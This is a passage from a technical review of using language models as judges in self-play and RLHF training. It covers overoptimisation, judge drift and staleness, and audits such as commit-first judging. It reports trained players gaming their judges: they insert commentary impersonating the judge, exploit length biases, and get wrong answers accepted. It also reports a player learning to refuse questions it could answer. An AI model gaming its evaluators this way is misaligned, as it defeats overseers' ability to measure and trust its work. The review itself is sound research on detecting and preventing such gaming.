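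The player's accuracy on new problems rose at first, peaked at 72.6%, and then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward curve didn't show the peak, so a developer without the answer key would not have known when to stop. This pattern is more awkward than Zhou's flat line, because a frozen judge whose scores matched the early gains still looks trustworthy when its scores become unreliable.

The player used crude tricks such as inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Because the judge was frozen, this shows that a judge can behave differently on new answers without having drifted.

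Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second debater to criticise each solution before the judge ruled. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for longer, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. But without a word limit, the critic also learned to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something is added to prevent it. The experiments are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because Wang's strongest judge was only partly fooled in the time available.

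### What a hidden key can miss

An answer key usually covers questions that the player never trained on, so it can miss some damage that is limited to the training questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge accepted its own player's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. The players had memorised most of the wrongly rewarded answers one at a time.

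This seems to conflict with Zhou's results, where the gaming showed up on new questions. The likely explanation is that a wrong fact is specific to one question, while a persuasive style works on all of them. Style did carry over in Yue and Vance's experiments, where a player whose grader rewarded long answers also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that reward from a judge carried over to new problems better than reward from an answer key did.

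A judge's verdicts on one category of question can also change how a player responds to untrained questions in that category, and an average may not show this. Among 750 training questions, one player correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states such as the Ottoman Empire, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions it had never trained on, the player refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When "I don't know" was blocked, it got 94% of the refused questions right, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

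In a follow-up, Yue and Vance edited only those 12 verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. So it helps to score answers against the key separately for each type of question, and to include some training questions as well as new ones.

The measured gain also depends on how the player produces its answers. Wang's smaller player, trained on the 7B Qwen judge's verdicts, went from 23% to 47% accuracy on training questions when it sampled answers at random, as it did during training. Its accuracy hardly changed when it gave its single most likely answer to held-out questions. Training had mostly concentrated the random samples on answers the player already favoured, which makes a sampled answer more reliable but doesn't mean the player can solve new problems. The same thing happened when Wang trained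 on the answer key, so it is not a sign of gaming the judge.

Answer keys also contain errors. In Fetanat's tests, one set of coding problems omitted the function names that the unit tests expected. Supplying the names in a separate run raised the base model's chance of at least one success in 128 attempts from 12% to 79%. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the key had marked wrong, and found that the program reading the final number had made a mistake in 5.7% of them. This kind of error is harmless if it stays constant, but becomes a problem when training changes the format of the answers, which happened in some of Wang's runs.

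### Auditing a judge by making it answer first

Zhou's commit-first rule, which requires the judge to give its own answer before it compares, can also be used to audit the judge on tasks with exact answers. The judge marks the same answers twice, once in the usual way and once under the rule. A large difference between the two pass rates means the judge is accepting answers it would not have reached itself.

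Having the judge commit to its own answer first cut its false-positive rate on the trained player's wrong answers from 0.719 to 0.012. In a version that hid the player's answer completely, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after self-play. At those rates, the judge would pass about 21% of answers before training and 20% after, almost exactly the player's true accuracy. A developer without an answer key could have seen from these pass rates that the 22-point gain was false.

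The method also works as a reward. Zhou trained the player on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the player's answer. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

These results depend on a judge that can do the task, as Zhou's 4B judge could. On the harder programming problems, committing first reduced an 8B judge's best-of-16 gap from 0.378 to 0.227, which is still large. It increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

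Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple model of this dependence. Suppose that a judge without a reference can only compare an answer with the one it would give itself, and let *c* be the share of questions it gets right. If there are many possible answers, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one is at most

(1 + *c*) / 2

A judge that can solve 30% of the questions can mark answers with up to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Zhou's judge could solve 93%, so it could have reached 96.5%, but it reached only about 53% when it marked the trained player's answers in the ordinary way. A judge's ability to solve the problems limits its accuracy, and seeing a persuasive answer first can keep its accuracy far below that limit.

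Chen and colleagues warn that a judge can appear to recognise right answers just by scoring easy questions higher, because easy questions tend to get more right answers. An audit should therefore compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the method on four small programming tasks. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and run records. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches, and the best two from each batch seeded the next. Half of the selection score came from visible unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel then used hidden tests to count the programs that scored at least 0.8 but were wrong. Sonnet solved two of the tasks from the start, which left nothing to measure on them.

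On a task to merge overlapping intervals, ordinary judging gave high scores to 90 wrong programs out of 96 in one run and 93 in another. The winning program merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Committing first reduced the count to 0 in both runs.

On a task about reading durations from text, committing first made things worse, raising the count from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. In one of those runs, the surviving programs scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution, while their selection score averaged 0.99.

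Gozel suggests checking the judge in advance by having it solve the tasks several times and running its solutions against hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence here. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times and, when judging in the ordinary way, let through only 4 wrong programs out of 96. With only three attempts, the interval result may be partly luck. A judge that solves a task a third of the time could easily have committed to a wrong program and stuck with it for the whole run.

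Every experiment here needed tasks with checkable answers, because that is the only way to know that a judge was fooled. It is unknown how far the numbers carry over to essays or advice. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it harder to tell persuasive answers from sound ones on such tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. Zhou's larger judge accepted 77% of the smaller judge's errors, so the more powerful model would also need checking, for instance against human ratings.

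## Simulations in which the judge is retrained each round

On tasks without an answer key, people can judge whether the player has improved, but tracking a training run closely takes more human comparisons than most researchers can pay for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model and training smaller judges to imitate it. A gold reward model can score any number of answers at any point in training, and its preferences are correct by definition within the simulation.

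### The gold reward model

The simulation works like this:

1. The player writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way.
3. A smaller judge, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns to predict these preferences. Papers usually call it the proxy.
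4. The player trains to raise the judge's score. The gold model scores the player's answers too, but only as a measurement.

The judge's score rose throughout training, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It happened later and was less severe with larger judges and with more comparisons.

A gold model is more consistent than people are. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. They therefore flipped a quarter of the gold labels when they rebuilt the simulation with open models. When they picked the best of many answers by the average score of five judges, overoptimisation appeared with the noisy labels but not with the clean ones. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores prevented it in both cases.

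### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues measured how far the player had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same answers. Its unit is the nat. Let *d* be the square root of this divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed

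R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α sets the basic gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the player moves away. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines.

Now suppose that developers divide the same distance into *k* equal rounds and train a new judge on fresh comparisons at the start of each. A round covers a distance of d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the *k* rounds gives

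R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit over a single round is therefore βd log k. For β = 0.1, d = 10 and k = 4, it is 0.1 × 10 × 1.386, or about 1.39 standard deviations of the gold scores.

Retraining the judge each round helps because each round stops while the curve is still rising steeply. With α = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, a single round would end at 0.70, slightly below the peak of 0.74 it reached at a distance of about 7.4. Four rounds, each covering a distance of 2.5, would end at 2.08.

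Gao and colleagues extrapolated this formula without having run any multi-round experiments. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Taken literally, the formula implies that the benefits grow without limit as rounds are added, but the researchers expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

Retraining also leaves the α term unchanged, and that term includes the effect of ordinary noise. Some answers score high only by luck, and a new judge of the same kind will make new random errors that the player can benefit from.

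### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the kind of experiment the formula describes. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a gold model in place of the humans. The player was Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million parameters. The gold model was the one Coste and colleagues had used, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback.

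In each of four rounds, the latest player wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new judge on these choices, starting from the same base model each time, and then trained the player against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the player on 2,000 other instructions. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

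They compared several ways of carrying material from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Keeping all rounds gave the highest gold scores |
| Judges | Latest only; average score; lowest score; averaged weights | Combining judges helped little at 70M and more at 160M |
| Player | Continue from the latest; start from a blend of earlier weights; restart from the base player | Restarting was the most robust |

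When all comparisons were kept and the player was restarted each round, the gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed over successive rounds. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues plot the gap as curves and do not tabulate it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the player had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, whichever way they combined the comparisons.

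Restarting also makes the rounds easier to compare. Every player starts from the same point and trains for the same number of steps, so a higher gold score in round 4 than in round 1 is due to a better judge rather than more training.

Average scores can hide part of the remaining gap, because training pushes the player towards the answers with the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues so also compared the full distributions of the judge's scores and the gold scores, after putting both on a common scale. Retraining reduced the mismatch at the start of a round, but in every round it grew again once the player had moved far from the answers the judge had learned from. It grew fastest in the first round.

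The judges may have improved because their data was fresher or because they had more of it. Each judge trained on all the comparisons collected so far, about 1,000 in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, judges with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so quantity could matter a lot. But later judges also did better when the amount of data stayed constant, which suggests that freshness helped too. A judge trained on 4,000 comparisons of the base player's answers would help separate the two effects.

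Continuing from the latest player gave the worst results. It overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, although each new judge had learned from its latest answers. Long training had reduced the variety of its answers, so even a better judge had little to choose between. Starting from a blend of earlier weights brought steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still scored poorly. Self-play loops such as Yuan and colleagues' continue from the latest player, so retraining the judge may not undo the harm done by training against an earlier one.

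These results don't cleanly test Gao and colleagues' formula. A restarted player doesn't accumulate distance over the rounds, and its gains come from better judges, whereas the formula assumes that α and β never change. The continuing player is closer to what the formula describes, but it trained well past the peak, and the benefit the formula predicts comes from stopping early. It remains open whether many short rounds work as well as the formula predicts.

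### A world with 4,096 possible answers

Wolf and colleagues' judges received correct labels in every round. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026), a post on a personal blog, simulates a loop without correct labels. Each answer is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible answers. A fixed formula gives each one a true quality. The player and judge are both small neural networks. The judge first learns to agree partly with true quality, then keeps updating on the player's outputs with no further access to true quality. Because Sarr could list every answer, the measurements contain no sampling error.

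In the basic loop, true quality rose in the first round and then hardly moved. The judge's alignment, meaning the rank correlation between its scores and true quality, dropped sharply at first and never recovered. The judge's scores kept rising throughout. By the third round, the player was giving almost the same answer every time.

Sarr then varied how the judge changed. These are averages at the end of training:

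| Judge | True quality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every player update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodically reset to its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Updated once every 10 player updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Updated every 10, with some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuously corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

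Sarr concludes that the loop works better when the judge changes more slowly than the player. That can't be the whole explanation, because a frozen judge doesn't change at all and did barely better than the basic loop. The frozen judge was also better aligned than the slowly updated one, but its player ended up worse. Alignment over all 4,096 answers may be the wrong measure for a player that soon concentrates on a few of them.

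The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the basic loop, one of the five runs got stuck at a much lower quality and pulled the average down. Averaging several judges raised the mean mostly by preventing such a run; it did not improve the good runs. Sarr also tried three slower update schedules and reported the best, which a developer could not identify without access to true quality.

### Why outside labels matter

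A changing judge can improve because a player that exploits a weakness also produces examples of it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give a calculation that shows how. Suppose the judge gives an answer the score *r*, and an outside source gives it the correct value *u*. One small training step on the squared error changes the judge's score for that answer by approximately

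−η(r − u)G

where η is the learning rate and G is a positive number that measures how sensitive the score is to the judge's weights. If the judge overrates the answer, r − u is positive and the score falls.

In a closed loop, the label comes from the judge itself or from a closely related model. If the label is the judge's own score, then u = r and the correction is zero, however wrong the score is. Training on the answers the judge scored highest and lowest changes the judge by reinforcing its existing preferences. A rise in the gold score over Wolf and colleagues' four rounds therefore gives no reason to expect a similar rise from four rounds of self-rewarding training.

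Some loops without human labels can get labels from how the answers were constructed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Self-Taught Evaluators, which constructs a better and a worse answer to each instruction and keeps the judge's reasoning only when its verdict matches that ordering. The label doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, but it is wrong if the "worse" answer isn't actually worse. A judge trained without outside labels doesn't have to deteriorate. Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero's judge improved from 92.61% to 93.95% on a fixed benchmark.

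Reweighting old outside labels, as Ackermann and colleagues do, can also help for a while. But their bound on the judge's error grows with the largest weight, so the guarantee weakens if a few old comparisons need large weights.

Retraining the judge on new, correct labels each round does not guarantee that the player will stay near the best answer. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, the player searched a ten-dimensional space for the point of highest value. The judge was a small neural network. In each of 4,000 rounds, it received the true values of five new points and trained on the 50 most recent points. The player approached the best point and then drifted away from it.

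This was particularly likely when the judge was too small to represent the true values. Larger judges often did substantially better. A small judge may be unable to correct one error without making another, and the player then moves to the new error.

Gauthier and colleagues propose using the judge's drift to adjust the player's reward. If a judge retrained on outside labels scores an answer lower than its predecessor did, the predecessor probably overrated it, so the player should receive less reward for similar answers. They tested this on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 rounds. Compared with a player trained the ordinary way, the resulting player won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that calculated the judge's error directly from the outside labels won 440 and lost 256. The drift therefore contained some information about the judge's mistakes, but much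 less than the labels did. In a closed loop, the same drop in score might only mean that the judge's criteria had changed.

### Errors that the gold model shares

The gold model is itself an imperfect imitation of people. Its score for an answer can be written as

gold score = human preference + s

where *s* is the gold model's error. If the judge makes the same error and adds one of its own, *e*, then

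judge's score = human preference + s + e

Subtracting the gold score from the judge's score leaves only *e*. Suppose training raises *s* by 0.5 and *e* by 0.2 without improving the answers. The judge's score then rises by 0.7 and the gold score by 0.5, which looks like a real gain of 0.5 with modest overoptimisation, even though the answers are no better.

Retraining the judge on gold labels reduces *e* but not *s*. A judge that didn't already share the gold model's error would learn it from the labels. The narrowing gap in Wolf and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that judges came to agree with the gold model, but only indirect evidence about people.

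This problem is probably worse when the two models are alike. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their reward models, including the gold one, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. It may also be easier to train a judge to imitate a similar model than to imitate people, in which case the simulations exaggerate how quickly retraining closes the gap.

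A much larger gold model may still share the judge's errors. Wolf and colleagues' gold model had over 40 times as many parameters as their largest judge, but Zhou, testing against a hidden answer key, found that wrong answers that fooled one judge often fooled larger and unrelated ones. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the simulated human preferences came from a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the same base model as the player. They used a larger model from another family, Qwen3.5-9B, for the final comparisons, so their result is less likely to depend on peculiarities of Llama.

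*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a high gold score can be hard to interpret. Scores from its gold judge, the large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, revealed severe reward hacking in players that had trained on judges without explicit reasoning. Players that had trained on reasoning judges, built from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reached almost the highest possible reward and also scored increasingly well with the gold judge. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that they had discovered an effective strategy. The gold scores are compatible with the players having learned either to write better answers or to use a style that both judges score highly.

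Because a gold model can share the judge's errors, it is more reliable when it disagrees with the judge than when it agrees. If the judge's score rises and the gold score falls, the player has probably found a weakness in the judge that the gold model doesn't share. If both scores rise, the player may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both models share.

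## Before-and-after tests of judge replacement

The most direct test for referee drift is to give the old and new versions of a judge the same saved answers and compare their scores. The test doesn't need an answer key, so it suits essays and advice, but without one it can't show which version is right.

Comparing the two judges' scores on the same answers is more precise than comparing their averages over different answers. In the Qwen test below, the old judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across proposals, while the difference between the two judges' scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of 1.14. Giving each judge a different set of proposals would have nearly doubled the margin of error. Comparing answer by answer also shows whether all the scores moved together or some rose while others fell.

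### Three version changes

Zhang and Yang applied this test to three pairs of open-weight models. They used 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, which came with reviewers' soundness ratings and lists of confirmed weaknesses. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed a wider pool. They preregistered each of six stages, fixing the prompts, settings and analysis code before any judge produced output for that stage, and logged 17 later amendments. The project used 14,882 judge calls.

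| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Mean shift on wider pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Rank correlation, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation, each version with itself | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.34 and 0.76 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

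The shifts are in standard deviations. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Turnover is the share of the old judge's top 30% that is missing from the new judge's top 30%, which would be about 70% if the two rankings were unrelated.

Knowing that a judge is newer doesn't seem to help predict whether it will be stricter or more lenient, though developers often expect it to be stricter. Qwen clearly became more lenient. Gemma appeared to become stricter, but this is uncertain because the margin of error on the wider pool includes zero. In two later comparisons on the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model.

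Gemma's average change was small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. In a self-play loop, a change like this would make a real improvement look bigger than it did under the old judge. The new judge might still be more accurate, since its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

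Some of the turnover is ordinary randomness. When the same Qwen version scored the pool twice, 24% to 29% of its top 30% changed, so the new version added about 12 percentage points. The figures for the other two pairs are less certain. An appendix on repeated scoring implies turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, whereas the main results give 39% and 59%. Mistral's figure probably depends heavily on how the analysis breaks ties, because the new version gave almost every proposal the same score.

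### A collapse that looks like leniency

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score. In the Mistral family, the gap between scores for clean and flawed anchors shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations, while it widened in the other two families. From its average score alone, Mistral-Small 3.2 would appear only to have become more lenient, as Qwen did, though by a larger amount.

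Zhang and Yang checked their own software and found no fault. The model wrote specific comments on each proposal. When they asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones (8.75 against 8.0), which its predecessor had failed to do. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, made no difference. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version.

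The same model worked reasonably well on 48 pieces of code. It was much more lenient than its predecessor, with an average score of 6.83 instead of 5.04, but it still separated correct programs from faulty ones. So testing a judge on one kind of task, or with one prompt, doesn't establish that it is safe to use with another.

The old Mistral was also a poor judge. Its rank correlation with itself was only 0.34, so much of the disagreement between the versions comes from noise in the old version's scores.

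A collapse like this would probably be easy to notice in a loop such as Yuan and colleagues', which discards pairs of answers with equal grades, because the loop would suddenly run out of training pairs. A loop that breaks ties at random would keep running and train the player on noise.

### What calibration can repair

Zhang and Yang tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight line:

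new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

They fitted γ and δ on 24 anchors and decided in advance that the conversion had to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. On Qwen it overcorrected, changing a gap of 0.18 standard deviations to 0.20 in the opposite direction. The old Gemma had given every anchor between 6 and 8 points, too narrow a range to determine the slope, and the conversion increased the gap from 0.06 to 0.74.

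More representative examples helped Qwen. With 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, the conversion passed in 77% of trials for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma.

Converting scores to correct the average leaves most of the disagreement about individual proposals. Fitting a line to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the differences from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Much of the remaining disagreement for Qwen is probably noise, since the differences correlated only weakly (0.25) with those from a second round of scoring. For Gemma that correlation was 0.81, so the two versions consistently disagree about particular proposals.

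This kind of conversion keeps the old judge's ranking, so it cannot correct differences in how the two judges rank answers. For the GPT pair, calibration reduced disagreement over which proposals reached a pass mark of 6 from 33% to 19%, but it could not change which proposals were in the top 30%. Calibration could therefore help a self-play loop that accepts every answer above a fixed score, but it would have no effect on a loop that trains on the highest-scored answer to each prompt.

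### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer judge may score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same neutral facts about each proposal. If knowledge explained the gap in scores, these facts should have closed it.

Across 128 proposals, the gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations with the packet, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.143 or more. A placebo packet, with general statements about the research area and nothing about the proposal itself, shrank the gap by 0.11 to 0.17. The small effect therefore seems to come from adding any packet.

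Better information could still have an effect, because the packets touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers confirmed. Lists of defects covered 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a preregistered repeat on Mistral found no effect. Nobody has yet tried the test with notes written by experts.

Zhang and Yang also tested clean proposals with a list of defects from a different proposal attached. The old Qwen took 0.95 points off these proposals, and the new one took off 0.30. In loops that show the judge a critic's comments, a judge update can therefore change how many points the player loses to a mistaken criticism. A test without any criticism would not detect this change.

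### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang turned their findings into an audit that takes about 200 judge calls. Both versions score the anchors several times, and the developer then runs three tests in order:

1. **Can the new judge still tell answers apart?** If more than half of its scores are the same number, or if its average scores for clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, withhold it.
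2. **Has the order changed?** If the rank correlation between the versions is lower than each version's correlation with itself, rescore the old answers with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. **Has only the level moved?** If the versions disagree about whether more than 10% of the anchors reach the pass mark, calibrate.

The order matters because each remedy works only for a judge that has passed the earlier tests.

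The researchers formalised the thresholds after they had part of the data, so the audit's success on the three original pairs is not independent evidence. The GPT and DeepSeek comparisons are a better check because the thresholds were fixed beforehand. In both, the audit found a working judge and recommended calibration. The versions disagreed about the pass mark on 12.5% and 16.7% of the anchors.

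However, those two checks used only the first and third tests. The second would have flagged the GPT pair as well, since the rank correlation on the anchors was 0.85 between the two versions, but 0.89 and 0.92 when each version was compared with itself. It would also have flagged all three original pairs, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a change of level. A test that flags nearly every update does little to help choose a remedy, so this one probably needs a minimum size of change to flag, such as a certain amount of extra turnover.

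Self-play developers can mostly avoid this problem by rescoring saved answers every time they replace the judge. Judging a few hundred answers takes little compute compared with a round of training, and the rescored answers need no calibration.

The choice of anchors affects the audit more than their number does. About 24 were enough for a working judge, provided they included both clean and flawed examples. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws could not be used for the first test. The gap between clean and flawed anchors was unreliable by itself and detected the collapsed Mistral in only 51% of resampled anchor sets. The share of identical scores was a much more reliable signal.

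Anchors can also give inaccurate estimates of the size of a change. They overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on the wider pool. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a larger sample when a result falls close to a threshold.

### Is the new judge more accurate?

A before-and-after test can also measure accuracy if people have already decided which answer in each pair is better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared two ways of upgrading a judge. One used larger Qwen3 models, going from 1.7 to 4, 14 and then 32 billion parameters. The other went through four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

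Eighteen tests compared neighbouring models on three sets of paired answers, with a correction for the number of tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, and also raised accuracy on a sample from Chatbot Arena, where the labels come from users' votes. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, a set of general questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was no better than the smallest one (76.9% against 77.9%).

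Stronger judges were still biased, but less so. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the MiniMax models.

Two judges with similar accuracy can still disagree often. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they can disagree on up to 40%, which happens when they never make a mistake on the same pair. *Correlated Errors* found that accurate models tend to share mistakes, but the overlap can be small. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had similar overall scores as judges. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

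In self-play, a new judge with the same benchmark accuracy can therefore still reward different behaviour. Switching to another developer's model is even riskier. When Zhang and Yang treated pairs of judges from different families as replacements, turnover in the top 30% ranged from 40% to 77%.

### Old judges and newer answers

All of these tests keep the answers fixed, so they can't detect a stale judge. Detecting one requires keeping the judge fixed and having it score answers from newer models.

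In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B. Each test item was a pair of answers by the same model to the same question, one right and one wrong. Judges evaluated each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

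On competition mathematics questions they had not trained on, the judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the newer models' answers. Judges without any special training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so part of the loss came from the newer models' answers being harder to judge, not from staleness.

Comparing the old judges with judges trained on newer answers separates the two explanations. These are the results for judges built on Mistral-Small 24B with the training method that showed the largest loss:

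| | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Judge trained on newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each judge did best on the kind of answers it had learned from. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain this, because if the newer answers were harder, both judges would do worse on them. The second judge also wasn't better overall from training on newer answers, or it would have beaten the first judge on both older and newer ones. Ackermann and colleagues describe the pattern as covariate shift, which means that the inputs to a model change while the correct way to label them stays the same.

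The table also shows how staleness differs from drift. Rescoring the older answers with the first judge would give 71.4% again, because the study used no random sampling, so a drift test would detect no drift. The first judge is still stale, because a judge trained on newer answers is 5.9 points more accurate on those answers. Replacing the first judge fixes the staleness but introduces drift. The new judge is 2.9 points less accurate on the older answers, so it must disagree with the first judge on at least 2.9% of those pairs.

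Across all the models and training methods, fresh training on newer answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the gain was 1.3 to 4.4 points. Staleness therefore seems to vary with the subject.

Loops often keep training the existing judge instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this with one training method and describe the result as nearly as good as fresh training for two of the three models. But on new questions, continued training recovered only 3.3 of a possible 7.0 points of accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral-Small 24B, and nothing for Ministral 8B. These results fit the design of Wolf and colleagues' simulations, which started each round's judge from the same base model but did not test continued training.

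### Better players make better mistakes

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when a stronger model writes the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to judge each other's answers to problems with known solutions, with no training to fool the judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, but its false-positive rate rose to 83% on those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

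This is probably because weaker models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often make an early error and then reason consistently from it, which makes their mistakes harder for the judge to detect.

A false-positive rate can therefore rise either because the player has gamed the judge or because the player has improved and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Improvement can't easily explain the GSM8K experiment described earlier, where the false-positive rate rose by 24 points while the player's accuracy stayed flat. But when accuracy is rising, a developer would need to look at the wrong answers to tell the two explanations apart.

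Frozen judges don't always become stale within a training run. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a frozen model to reward a four-billion-parameter player on mathematics problems. They found no significant decline in the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones over 310 training steps in any healthy run. The model did rank answers less well in a run that used its continuous score as the reward instead of a simple pass or fail. In that run, the player exploited a bias related to answer length until almost none of its answers finished.

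In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge whose stated probabilities had been adjusted to match real accuracy also remained reliable as the player changed. Its average reward never exceeded the player's true accuracy, measured on 25,600 answers per run.

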